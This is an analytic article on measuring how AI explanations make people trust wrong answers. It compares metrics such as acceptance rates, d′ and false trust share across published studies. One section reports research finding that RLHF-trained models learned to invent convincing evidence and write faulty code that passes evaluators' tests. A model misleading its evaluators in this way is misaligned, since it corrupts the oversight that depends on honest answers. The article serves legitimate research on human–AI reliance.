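# Measuring how far explanations lead people to trust wrong AI answers

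## Trust, reliance and persuasion: what has to be measured

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT usually give reasons along with their answers. These reasons can help readers check an answer, but they can also lead readers to accept a wrong one. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction run experiments to measure both effects. They typically show people a mixture of right and wrong answers, some with explanations and some without, and record what people believe and do.

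Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions. One question asked, roughly, how many grains of rice Sue would put on the last square of a Go board if she put one grain on the first square and doubled the amount on each square after that. ChatGPT used the wrong number of squares, so its answer was wrong. One participant judged the answer correct and noticed the error only after checking sources.

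In the first round of the study, ChatGPT's opening response was wrong in 13 tasks, and in 9 of them the participant's final answer agreed with it. Average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.97 when people agreed with a correct response. With 16 participants, these figures only illustrate the problem, but they suggest that people who accept a wrong answer may feel at least as sure as people who accept a right one.

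Researchers in this area use "explanation" loosely to mean the supporting detail that comes with an answer. Kim and colleagues point out that this detail gives reasons why the answer is right and need not describe how the model arrived at it.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards an AI system or one of its answers. Reliance is the person's behaviour: whether they adopt, change or reject an answer. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines. It defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It used a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour.

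Other factors affect every step from trust to action. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Someone else may follow advice they distrust because they have nothing better to go on. So researchers can't infer what people did from their trust scores, or how they felt about an answer from the fact that they accepted it.

Researchers have often used "trust" to mean both an attitude and reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), by Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), compares two experiments on whether explanations increase trust. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and defined trust as the percentage of machine predictions that people followed. This percentage rose when people were given explanations. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions, measured trust with a survey scale, and found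 that explanations did not change the scores. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured an attitude, and the two can diverge.

### Over-reliance and calibration

Over-reliance means accepting or acting on AI answers that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting answers that are right. Lee and See give examples of both from automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators refused to use automatic controllers at all.

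People should aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See credit the idea to earlier work by Bonnie Muir (1987) and by John Lee and Neville Moray (1994). Trust miscalibration is the mismatch between how much people trust answers and how often those answers are right. Measuring it requires both quantities, and a trust score supplies only the first, so an average rating of 6 out of 7 may be too high for one system and about right for another. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much empirical work still measures trust with a single overall self-report, although calibration depends on the system's capability and changes as people gain experience.

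Calibration on average is also not enough. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and a user believes each of its answers with 70% confidence. The user's trust is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help them find the 30% of answers that are wrong. Lee and See use a separate term, resolution, for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution matters most in the study of explanations, because a good explanation should make the reader more confident in right answers and less confident in wrong ones.

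### Four outcomes and two rates

An answer is either correct or wrong, and in the simplest experiment a person either accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Justified acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Justified rejection |

Each row gives one rate. The correct acceptance rate is the share of correct answers people accept, and the wrong acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers they accept. Discrimination is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and its simplest measure is the correct acceptance rate minus the wrong acceptance rate. Acceptance bias is a general readiness to accept answers, whether right or wrong, and the midpoint between the two rates is a rough measure of it.

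In an invented example, people who see no explanations accept 70% of correct AI answers and 40% of wrong ones. Researchers then try two styles of explanation on similar groups.

| | Correct acceptance rate | Wrong acceptance rate | Discrimination | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 55% |
| Persuasive style | 85% | 55% | 30 points | 70% |
| Informative style | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 55% |

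The persuasive style raises acceptance of both correct and wrong answers by 15 points, so people accept more answers but become no better at telling right from wrong. The informative style raises acceptance of correct answers and lowers acceptance of wrong ones, leaving general readiness to accept unchanged. A study that measured only correct answers would favor the persuasive style, since people accept 85% of them with it and 80% with the informative style. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call the first pattern "persuasive but not informative" and report it for some common kinds of chatbot explanation.

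Subtracting percentages is not the only way to do this. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick a signal out of noise, offers another pair of numbers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. With H for the correct acceptance rate and F for the wrong acceptance rate:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

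The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, while c is negative when people lean towards acceptance and positive when they lean towards rejection. In the example, d′ is 0.78 and c is −0.14 without explanations, compared with 0.91 and −0.58 for the persuasive style and 1.37 and −0.16 for the informative one.

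The two methods give slightly different results for the persuasive style. Subtraction shows no change in discrimination, while d′ shows a small improvement because the step from 70% to 85% is longer on the bell curve than the step from 40% to 55%. Which result is right depends on whether people's impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to test that. A small gain on one scale and none on the other is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

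There is a practical snag too. A participant who sees four wrong answers and rejects them all has a wrong acceptance rate of zero, which makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends the usual repair, adding half a response to the count and one to the total, so that 0 out of 4 becomes 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. (That paper counts a caught error as the "hit", which leaves d′ as it is and reverses the sign of c.)

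### Why accuracy is a poor substitute

Many researchers report decision accuracy, which is how often people's final decisions are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 16 used decision accuracy, more than used any other measure. But decision accuracy depends on how often the AI is right.

If the questions in the earlier invented example are yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong answer leaves a person with the right one. When half the AI's answers are correct, people decide correctly 65% of the time without explanations, 65% with the persuasive style and 75% with the informative one. When 90% of the AI's answers are correct, the figures become 69%, 81% and 79%, so the persuasive style scores highest. It still doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It scores well because it makes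 them accept more answers, and at this level of AI accuracy even accepting every answer unread would score 90%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definitions of reliance lead to a contradiction. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed the AI too little. Yet when researchers count the errors, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance by the usual definition.

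They define reliance as how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, and over-reliance as doing so more often than an ideal decision-maker would with the same information. They then split the person's lost score into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

Some wrong answers look right to any sensible reader, so it is unfair to call every accepted error a failure of judgment. This is less of a problem for reporting the wrong acceptance rate, as long as the correct acceptance rate is reported with it. How much acceptance is too much depends on the AI's accuracy and on how serious each kind of error is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes". Better discrimination between correct and wrong answers, at a given level of acceptance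 bias, helps in every case.

People do not always lean towards accepting AI advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, and looked at cases where a person's own judgment conflicted with the AI's. People adopted the AI's advice 34% of the time when it was correct, and about 20% of the time when it was wrong and their own answer was correct. They therefore discriminated between correct and wrong advice by about 14 percentage points, but leaned strongly towards rejecting advice overall. Four of the datasets also included AI advice with explanations, several of which were heatmaps or highlighted words. The researchers found no clear overall pattern in discrimination or bias in these four datasets. Fluent written arguments may well affect people differently.

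Those percentages are low partly because they leave out everyone who agreed with the AI from the start. The broad definition of over-reliance counts anyone who accepts a wrong AI answer, including people who already believed it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, under which a person over-relies only if they first had the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one. This comes closer to measuring influence, but it excludes people who had no view and took whatever the AI offered.

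### Persuasion needs a baseline

An explanation has persuaded people if they would have answered differently without it. Showing this requires a baseline measurement without the explanation, either from the same people beforehand or from a comparison group. The baseline is needed because high trust in a wrong answer could come from the explanation, from a good opinion of AI in general, or from the wrong answer sounding more likely than the truth.

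In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, with 308 participants, 82.8% agreed with a wrong answer when it came with an explanation and no links to sources. That figure alone is misleading, because 78.2% agreed when the wrong answer had neither, so the explanation accounts for less than five percentage points. For correct answers, adding an explanation raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2%.

Discrimination was negative in this experiment, meaning that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, with or without an explanation. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, and on such questions the wrong answer tends to be the plausible one.

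In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the last conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer, so it was right about half the time. Students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

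Some of that rise in confidence may not be persuasion. The experimenters chose a question on which each student felt especially unsure, and very low scores tend to rise somewhat when people are asked again. Unsure people also sometimes change their answers by chance, and Jones and colleagues allowed for this with a baseline. If c is a person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 (not the bias measure above), the expected rate of switching by chance is (1 − c)/2, which is half for someone who is guessing and zero for someone who is certain. The baseline averaged 40%, and the model got students to switch 79% of the time. The effect is large even after subtracting the baseline, but the baseline comes from a formula, not from a group of students who answered the question twice without a conversation in between.

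The choice of baseline also determines which effects an experiment can separate. Comparing an explained answer with no answer mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of seeing the AI's answer. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues found that conversations were substantially more persuasive than a single line stating only the answer. Even that comparison doesn't show whether the content of an explanation matters or only its presence. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no useful information produced about as much trust as real ones. Such placebo explanations are a stricter baseline and would suit studies of fluent but wrong arguments.

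### Kinds of measure

Researchers can ask people to rate their trust in each answer on a fixed scale, then compare average ratings across conditions. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) does this to compare wrong answers that have persuasive explanations with correct answers that have ordinary ones. Accept-or-reject judgments directly show how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If people estimate the probability that each answer is correct, researchers can compare those estimates with how often the answers are actually correct. Recording a person's answer before and after the AI's advice distinguishes a change of mind from existing agreement. Questionnaires, usually given at the end of a session, measure general attitudes to the system. Behaviour logs record what people do when nobody asks them for a judgment, such as whether they open a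 source or carry an error into their own work.

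## Accept or reject: the false trust study and how the choice of metric changes the result

Palod and colleagues, at Arizona State University, asked people to judge whether an AI's answers were correct. The ranking of the study's five conditions changes with the choice of measure.

The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the Joint Entrance Examination, India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. The researchers wanted participants who could follow the problems but not solve them, so that they would have to rely on whatever came with the answer. Each condition had about 25 people, and each person saw eight problems, four that the AI had answered correctly and four that it had answered wrongly. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every right judgment, so accepting a wrong answer cost them as much as rejecting a correct one.

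One group saw only the AI's answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the long text a model writes while working out its answer, including its doubts and second checks. A third group saw a summary of the trace, written by a separate model in under 250 words. A fourth saw a one-sided explanation. The researchers gave a model the problem and the answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even if it was wrong. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

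In one problem, the AI gave the correct value of an integral. The argument for its answer worked through a standard symmetry trick. The argument against it listed slips that a solver could have made, such as a wrong sign, but none was in the solution. A correct answer has no mistake to find, so the argument against it can only list possible ones. If the answer is wrong, that argument might include the actual mistake, which is how a two-sided explanation could help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

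For each problem, participants first said whether they knew the answer, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. After seeing the AI's answer, they judged it, rated their confidence and trust from 1 to 7, and said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

### The acceptance rates

| Condition | Correct acceptance rate | Wrong acceptance rate | Difference | False trust share |
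|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |

The false trust share is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the one-sided condition, people accepted 74 correct answers and 58 wrong ones, and 58 out of 132 is 43.9%. (Two of the groups seem to have had 24 members, because the percentages for the answer-only and two-sided conditions fit 96 judgments of each kind, not 100.)

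People who saw only the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, since they had little besides the problem to judge them by. They still accepted 57% of the answers.

The best condition depends on the metric. Traces produced the highest correct acceptance rate, while two-sided explanations produced the lowest wrong acceptance rate. The difference between the two rates is nearly the same for both conditions. One-sided explanations have the highest wrong acceptance rate, but the condition with no explanation has the worst false trust share.

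### Discrimination and bias in the five conditions

These columns mix discrimination with acceptance bias, which the signal detection measures d′ and c separate. Suppose each answer seems right to the reader to some degree. Correct answers seem more right on average, but the degree varies, so correct and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. The reader accepts any answer above some cut-off. Then d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in units of their spread, and c is the distance of the cut-off from the point halfway between the centers.

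In the trace condition, for example, people accepted 75% of correct answers. This puts the cut-off 0.67 units below the center of the curve for correct answers, because 75% of a bell curve lies above that point. They accepted 54% of wrong answers, which puts the same cut-off 0.10 units below the center of the curve for wrong answers. The distance between the two centers, d′, is therefore 0.57 units. The point halfway between them is 0.39 units above the cut-off, so c is −0.39, which means people leaned towards accepting answers.

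The values below are new calculations from the published rates. The intervals are approximate and treat all judgments as independent.

| Condition | d′ (discrimination) | 95% interval for d′ | c (acceptance bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.16 | −0.20 to 0.52 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.44 | 0.08 to 0.80 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 0.54 | 0.18 to 0.90 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.74 | −0.22 |
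| Reasoning trace | 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.94 | −0.39 |

All of these values of d′ are low. Someone with a d′ of 0.57 who saw a correct and a wrong answer side by side would pick the correct one about 66% of the time. With a d′ of 0.16, they would pick it about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pooling everyone's judgments tends to understate d′ when some people accept answers much more readily than others, but each person judged only four correct and four wrong answers, which is too few to calculate d′ reliably for individuals.

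### Persuasive, informative or both

Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and conclude that only two-sided explanations improve discrimination. Their figures don't support this for traces. Compared with the answer-only group, people who saw traces accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the correct answers and 0.2 points fewer of the wrong ones. One-sided explanations fit the description better because they raised acceptance of wrong answers too, but only by 3.8 points, compared with 13.6 points for correct answers.

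Traces and two-sided explanations led to equally accurate judgments, about 60% in both cases. The researchers argue that traces did this differently, by making people readier to accept both right and wrong answers. But with half of the answers wrong, being readier to accept does little for accuracy by itself. If people had told right answers from wrong ones only as well as the answer-only group did, even the best possible cut-off would have left a difference of about 6 points between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. With traces the difference was 21 points.

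The false trust study also describes the two-sided format as the only one that led people to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer-only group, but summaries and traces did too. People shown summaries accepted 66.0% of correct answers and 51.0% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% in the answer-only group. With traces, the improvement was very small.

People who saw two-sided explanations accepted 110 of 192 answers, the same number as people who saw only the answer, but more of the answers they accepted were correct. People who saw traces told correct answers from wrong ones about as well, and accepted 129 of 200. A fairer summary of the results would be that both kinds of explanation were informative, but only traces were also persuasive.

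Other evidence suggests that explanations can both help and mislead readers. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an online study of 68 people checking factual claims, correct reasoning and wording that expressed certainty both raised trust and confidence. Trusting correct reasoning could help a reader find the right answer, but trusting certain wording would help only if the model sounded more certain when it was right.

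A standard rule, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives for people checking AI-assisted work, shows how ready to accept people should be. Rearranged for this case, it is:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[k(1 − a)/a]

Here a is the AI's accuracy, k is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one, and ln is the natural logarithm. In this experiment a was 0.5 and the bonus made k equal to 1, so the best c was zero. All five groups were too ready to accept, and the groups with traces and one-sided explanations were furthest from zero. If the AI were right 95% of the time, with k still at 1 and d′ at the value found with traces, the best c would be about −5, which means accepting almost every answer. It would be zero only if accepting a wrong answer were 19 times worse than rejecting a correct one.

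Berger and colleagues found that people relied too little on the AI in one dataset, where the task was to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. People were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by following the AI more often, even if they had become no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### How much a hundred judgments can show

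With 100 judgments, an acceptance rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Palod and colleagues report 95% intervals for the wrong acceptance rate of 37% to 57% with two-sided explanations and 44% to 64% with the answer only. The two rates differ by about 7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, an experiment would need roughly 730 judgments of wrong answers in each condition, or about 180 people per condition if each person judges four wrong answers. For comparison, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) recruited 559 people for their experiment on reasoning traces.

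The intervals for d′ also overlap heavily. Traces scored 0.41 higher than the answer-only condition (95% interval for the difference: about −0.09 to 0.92), and two-sided explanations scored 0.38 higher (−0.13 to 0.89). Both intervals include zero, so we can't tell from these data whether either format improved discrimination, or conclude that only one did.

The choice of problems adds uncertainty that these intervals leave out. Four of the eight problems were the same for every participant, and the AI was wrong on two of those four, so about half of the judgments of wrong answers concern the same two problems. If the trace for one of them was unusually clumsy or smooth, it would have shifted the result for the whole condition.

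Palod and colleagues also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations as with two-sided ones (p = 0.017). The odds of judging an answer correctly were 0.72 times as high with the answer alone as with two-sided explanations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.97). They found no clear difference between traces and two-sided explanations in how often people accepted wrong answers (p = 0.14) or judged answers correctly (p = 0.93).

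Neither of the two significant results shows up clearly in the raw counts. For the second, the counts alone give an interval from about 0.50 to 1.11, which includes 1, the value for no difference. Allowing for variation between people and problems normally widens such an interval, but here the interval became narrower, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Wrong acceptance was 11 points higher with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones, which is the largest gap in wrong acceptance and the most plausible of the study's positive findings.

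### How the false trust share depends on the AI

A high false trust share can come from people who are easily fooled or from an AI that is often wrong. With H for the correct acceptance rate, F for the wrong acceptance rate and a for the AI's accuracy:

false trust share = (1 − a)F / [(1 − a)F + aH]

The formula divides the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted by the share of all answers that are accepted. In the one-sided condition, people accept 58% of wrong answers (F = 0.58) and 74% of correct answers (H = 0.74). At 50% accuracy, the formula gives the published figure of 43.9%. At 95% accuracy, it gives 0.029 / 0.732, or about 4%, even though people still accept 58% of wrong answers.

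| AI accuracy | Answer only | One-sided | Two-sided | Trace | Accepting regardless of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.3% | 43.9% | 40.9% | 41.9% | 50% |
| 80% | 18.3% | 16.4% | 14.8% | 15.3% | 20% |
| 95% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 5% |

The order of the conditions stays the same in every row because the number of wrong answers accepted per correct answer accepted equals (F/H) × (1 − a)/a, and the AI's accuracy changes only the second factor. So researchers can use the false trust share to rank conditions within one experiment if the AI is equally accurate in all of them. They can't compare shares between experiments whose AIs differ in accuracy, and they can't treat 43.9% as an estimate of how often users of a real chatbot are misled.

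The table also assumes that H and F stay the same as the AI improves, which is doubtful. People who learn that an AI is usually right may accept more of its answers without looking closely. The errors that a better AI still makes may also be harder to spot. Either change would raise F, making the false trust share at 95% accuracy higher than the table shows.

The false trust share also doesn't count the correct answers people reject. Someone who rejects 90% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones has a false trust share of only 17% when the AI is right half the time. Palod and colleagues also use a score called F0.5, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the correct acceptance rate and gives more weight to the first. Calculated from the acceptance rates, F0.5 is 0.61 for both traces and two-sided explanations and 0.54 for the answer alone.

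The dependence on accuracy can also distort comparisons between groups of people. The researchers divided the judgments by how well participants said they knew the problem. When participants saw only the answer, the false trust share was 29% if they said they knew the solution and 54% if they said they could not solve the problem. The AI could easily have been wrong more often on the problems that people found hardest, which may explain some of that gap.

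For problems people said they could not solve, traces gave the most accurate judgments (58.9%) and the lowest false trust share (43.9%), with two-sided explanations close behind at 56.7% and 45.9%. Two-sided explanations did best on problems people thought they might solve with more time, with 64.0% accuracy and a false trust share of 35.7%. Perhaps people need some grasp of a problem before they can weigh two arguments about it. But these groups are small, so the differences between formats within them may be due to chance.

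### Explanations that people find helpful

In 83.0% of cases, participants said a one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72.4% for two-sided explanations, 64.0% for summaries and 56.5% for traces. This is odd, because a model wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards from the problem and the answer alone. Only the traces, and the summaries made from them, contained anything the AI had written while working out its answer.

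We can calculate the underlying counts from the published percentages, and from those counts the acceptance rates for explanations that people found helpful and for those they did not.

| Condition | Found helpful: correct / wrong answers accepted | Not found helpful: correct / wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 79% / 60% | 50% / 50% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% / 45% | 52% / 50% |
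| Summary of the trace | 83% / 71% | 32% / 18% |
| Reasoning trace | 89% / 84% | 53% / 22% |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. They accepted far fewer answers when they did not find the trace helpful, and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports the researchers' worry about traces better than the overall averages do. It suggests that a trace can help people when its mistakes are visible, and that people accept a wrong answer with a trace that reads well almost as often as a correct one.

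The order of the questions weakens this reading. Participants judged the answer before rating the explanation, so anyone who had decided an answer was wrong had a reason to call its explanation unhelpful, and the ratings may partly reflect that earlier judgment. Some of the cells are also very small. For example, participants rated only 34 of the 200 one-sided explanations unhelpful.

Two-sided explanations show the opposite pattern: people discriminated well between right and wrong answers when they found the explanations helpful, and barely did when they didn't. Still, people liked the one-sided explanation best, and it had the highest wrong acceptance rate. A developer who asked users which format they found helpful would have picked it.

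### An earlier use: does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Developers do something similar when they train models on human feedback. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people give high ratings to wrong answers that sound right, training could produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using the wrong acceptance rate.

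One of their tasks was reading comprehension. A model had to pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The 35 evaluators mostly described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

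Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after training, counting only the questions that both versions got wrong. This is a good baseline for the reading questions because each had only two options. Both versions must therefore have chosen the same wrong answer, so only the argument for it had changed.

| Task | Source of the reward in training | Wrong acceptance rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
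| Reading | Human judgments of arguments about such passages | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' performance on the tasks. On the reading questions, the trained models made up more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators do not seem to have become lazier, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds) than on the original's (540 seconds).

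A higher wrong acceptance rate could mean only that people had become more willing to accept any answer. The researchers did not report a correct acceptance rate, but they did report evaluators' overall error rate, which rose from 40.8% to 48.2% for the model trained on general preferences. About half of the model's answers were correct both before and after training, so the correct acceptance rate minus the wrong acceptance rate is approximately one minus twice the error rate. This difference fell from about 18 points to about 4, so people also became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

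It is unclear how far this result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training cut the reading passages off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the passages at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded.

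Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on general preferences with the full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed at about 50%. They did not rerun the human evaluation or the other two set-ups. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting texts short is common in practice, and that a reward model without the passage stands in for human raters who have no time to check a long source.

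The criticism does not cast doubt on the finding that evaluators accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. The experiment also shows that rewarding arguments with little regard for whether they are true can make them more convincing. But it is weak evidence that standard training has this effect when the model has enough information to find the right answer.

*RLHS* (2025) later compared a model trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback that simulated hindsight about the consequences of its advice. In shopping scenarios, 200 people used AI advice to decide whether to buy a product and rated their satisfaction at once. Those who bought it learned only afterwards whether it met their needs. People's satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they had actually done with the model trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47), but it did with the model trained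 on simulated hindsight (p = 0.0005).

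## Varying the explanation and the correctness of the answer separately

On Wen and colleagues' reading questions, only the arguments for the wrong answers changed. Other comparisons change the answer and the explanation together. For example, Fan, Zhang and Yuan use the trust miscalibration gap, which is average trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations minus average trust in correct answers with ordinary ones. People may trust an answer less because it is wrong but more because its explanation is persuasive, and the gap can't separate these two effects.

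Researchers can separate them with a factorial design, which includes every combination of the features they vary. Here that means showing correct and wrong answers, each with a plain explanation for some people and a persuasive one for others. In an invented example, people rate their trust from 1 to 7:

| | Plain explanation | Persuasive explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 5.2 | 5.6 | +0.4 |
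| **Wrong answer** | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| **Correct minus wrong** | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Persuasive explanations raised trust in wrong answers by 0.8. The mixed comparison uses only two of the four averages and gives 4.8 − 5.2 = −0.4. Someone who saw only this number might wrongly conclude that persuasive explanations did little harm, since people still trusted the correct answers more.

To see what the mixed comparison contains, let W and C be average trust in wrong and correct answers, with 0 for plain explanations and 1 for persuasive ones. Then:

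W₁ − C₀ = (W₁ − W₀) − (C₀ − W₀) = 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4

The first bracket is the effect of persuasion on trust in wrong answers. The second is how well people given plain explanations told right answers from wrong ones. A result of −0.4 could also come from explanations that had no effect on people who could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (0 − 0.4), or from very persuasive explanations shown to people who could easily tell them apart (2.0 − 2.4).

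The mixed comparison can also exaggerate the harm from explanations. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people agreed with explained wrong answers 15.6 percentage points more often than with unexplained correct ones. But even when neither had an explanation, people agreed with the wrong answers 11 points more often.

### The difference in differences

With all four averages, researchers can compare the effect of persuasion on wrong answers with its effect on correct ones:

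(W₁ − W₀) − (C₁ − C₀) = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4

This is the difference in differences, which statisticians also call an interaction. The same four numbers in another order show why it measures a loss of discrimination:

(C₀ − W₀) − (C₁ − W₁) = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4

In this example, people trusted correct answers 1.2 points more than wrong ones when the explanations were plain, but only 0.8 points more when they were persuasive, so the difference in differences is 0.4. If it were zero, persuasion would have raised trust in correct and wrong answers equally, changing only acceptance bias. A negative value would mean that the persuasive explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average of the changes in trust for correct and wrong answers, 0.6 here, measures the general rise in trust.

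The result depends on treating every step of the rating scale as equal. Correct answers started at 5.2 and had less room to rise than wrong answers, which started at 4.0. If it takes as much extra conviction to move someone from 5.2 to 5.6 as from 4.0 to 4.8, people were still as able to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The result would not depend on equal steps if persuasion raised trust in wrong answers and lowered it in correct ones, because a rise and a fall differ however the steps are spaced.

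A difference in differences also needs a lot of data. It combines four averages instead of two, so with the same number of independent ratings behind each average, its variance is twice that of a simple comparison. In the example, detecting the difference in differences of 0.4 as reliably as the 0.8 rise in trust in wrong answers would take about eight times as many ratings of each kind. An experiment can therefore easily be large enough to show that explanations raise acceptance but far too small to show how they affect discrimination.

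### Explanations and sources in one experiment

Kim and colleagues used their think-aloud study to decide which features to vary. The study couldn't isolate the effect of explanations because ChatGPT explained its answers by default. Participants accepted ChatGPT's answer in 33 of the 34 tasks where its first response was correct and in most of those where it was wrong. They then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT whether it was sure, and gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

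Checking sources did seem to help. Over both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong answer, and in 7 of those cases they had looked at its sources. Some also became suspicious when a response contradicted itself. In one response, ChatGPT said that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each city had hosted them twice.

The researchers then ran the controlled experiment with 308 people. They wrote 12 factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant answered eight of them with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Theta's answer was correct or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw each of the eight combinations once.

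ChatGPT wrote an explanation for each of the two possible answers to every question, and the researchers deleted these explanations to make the unexplained versions. Correct and wrong answers therefore covered the same questions, and explained and unexplained answers differed only in the explanation. Participants received no feedback and did not know that Theta was wrong half the time.

The main measure of reliance was agreement, meaning that a person's final answer matched Theta's.

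| Theta's response | Agreed with correct answer | Agreed with wrong answer | Discrimination | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 72.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 80.5% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 70.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 78.4% |

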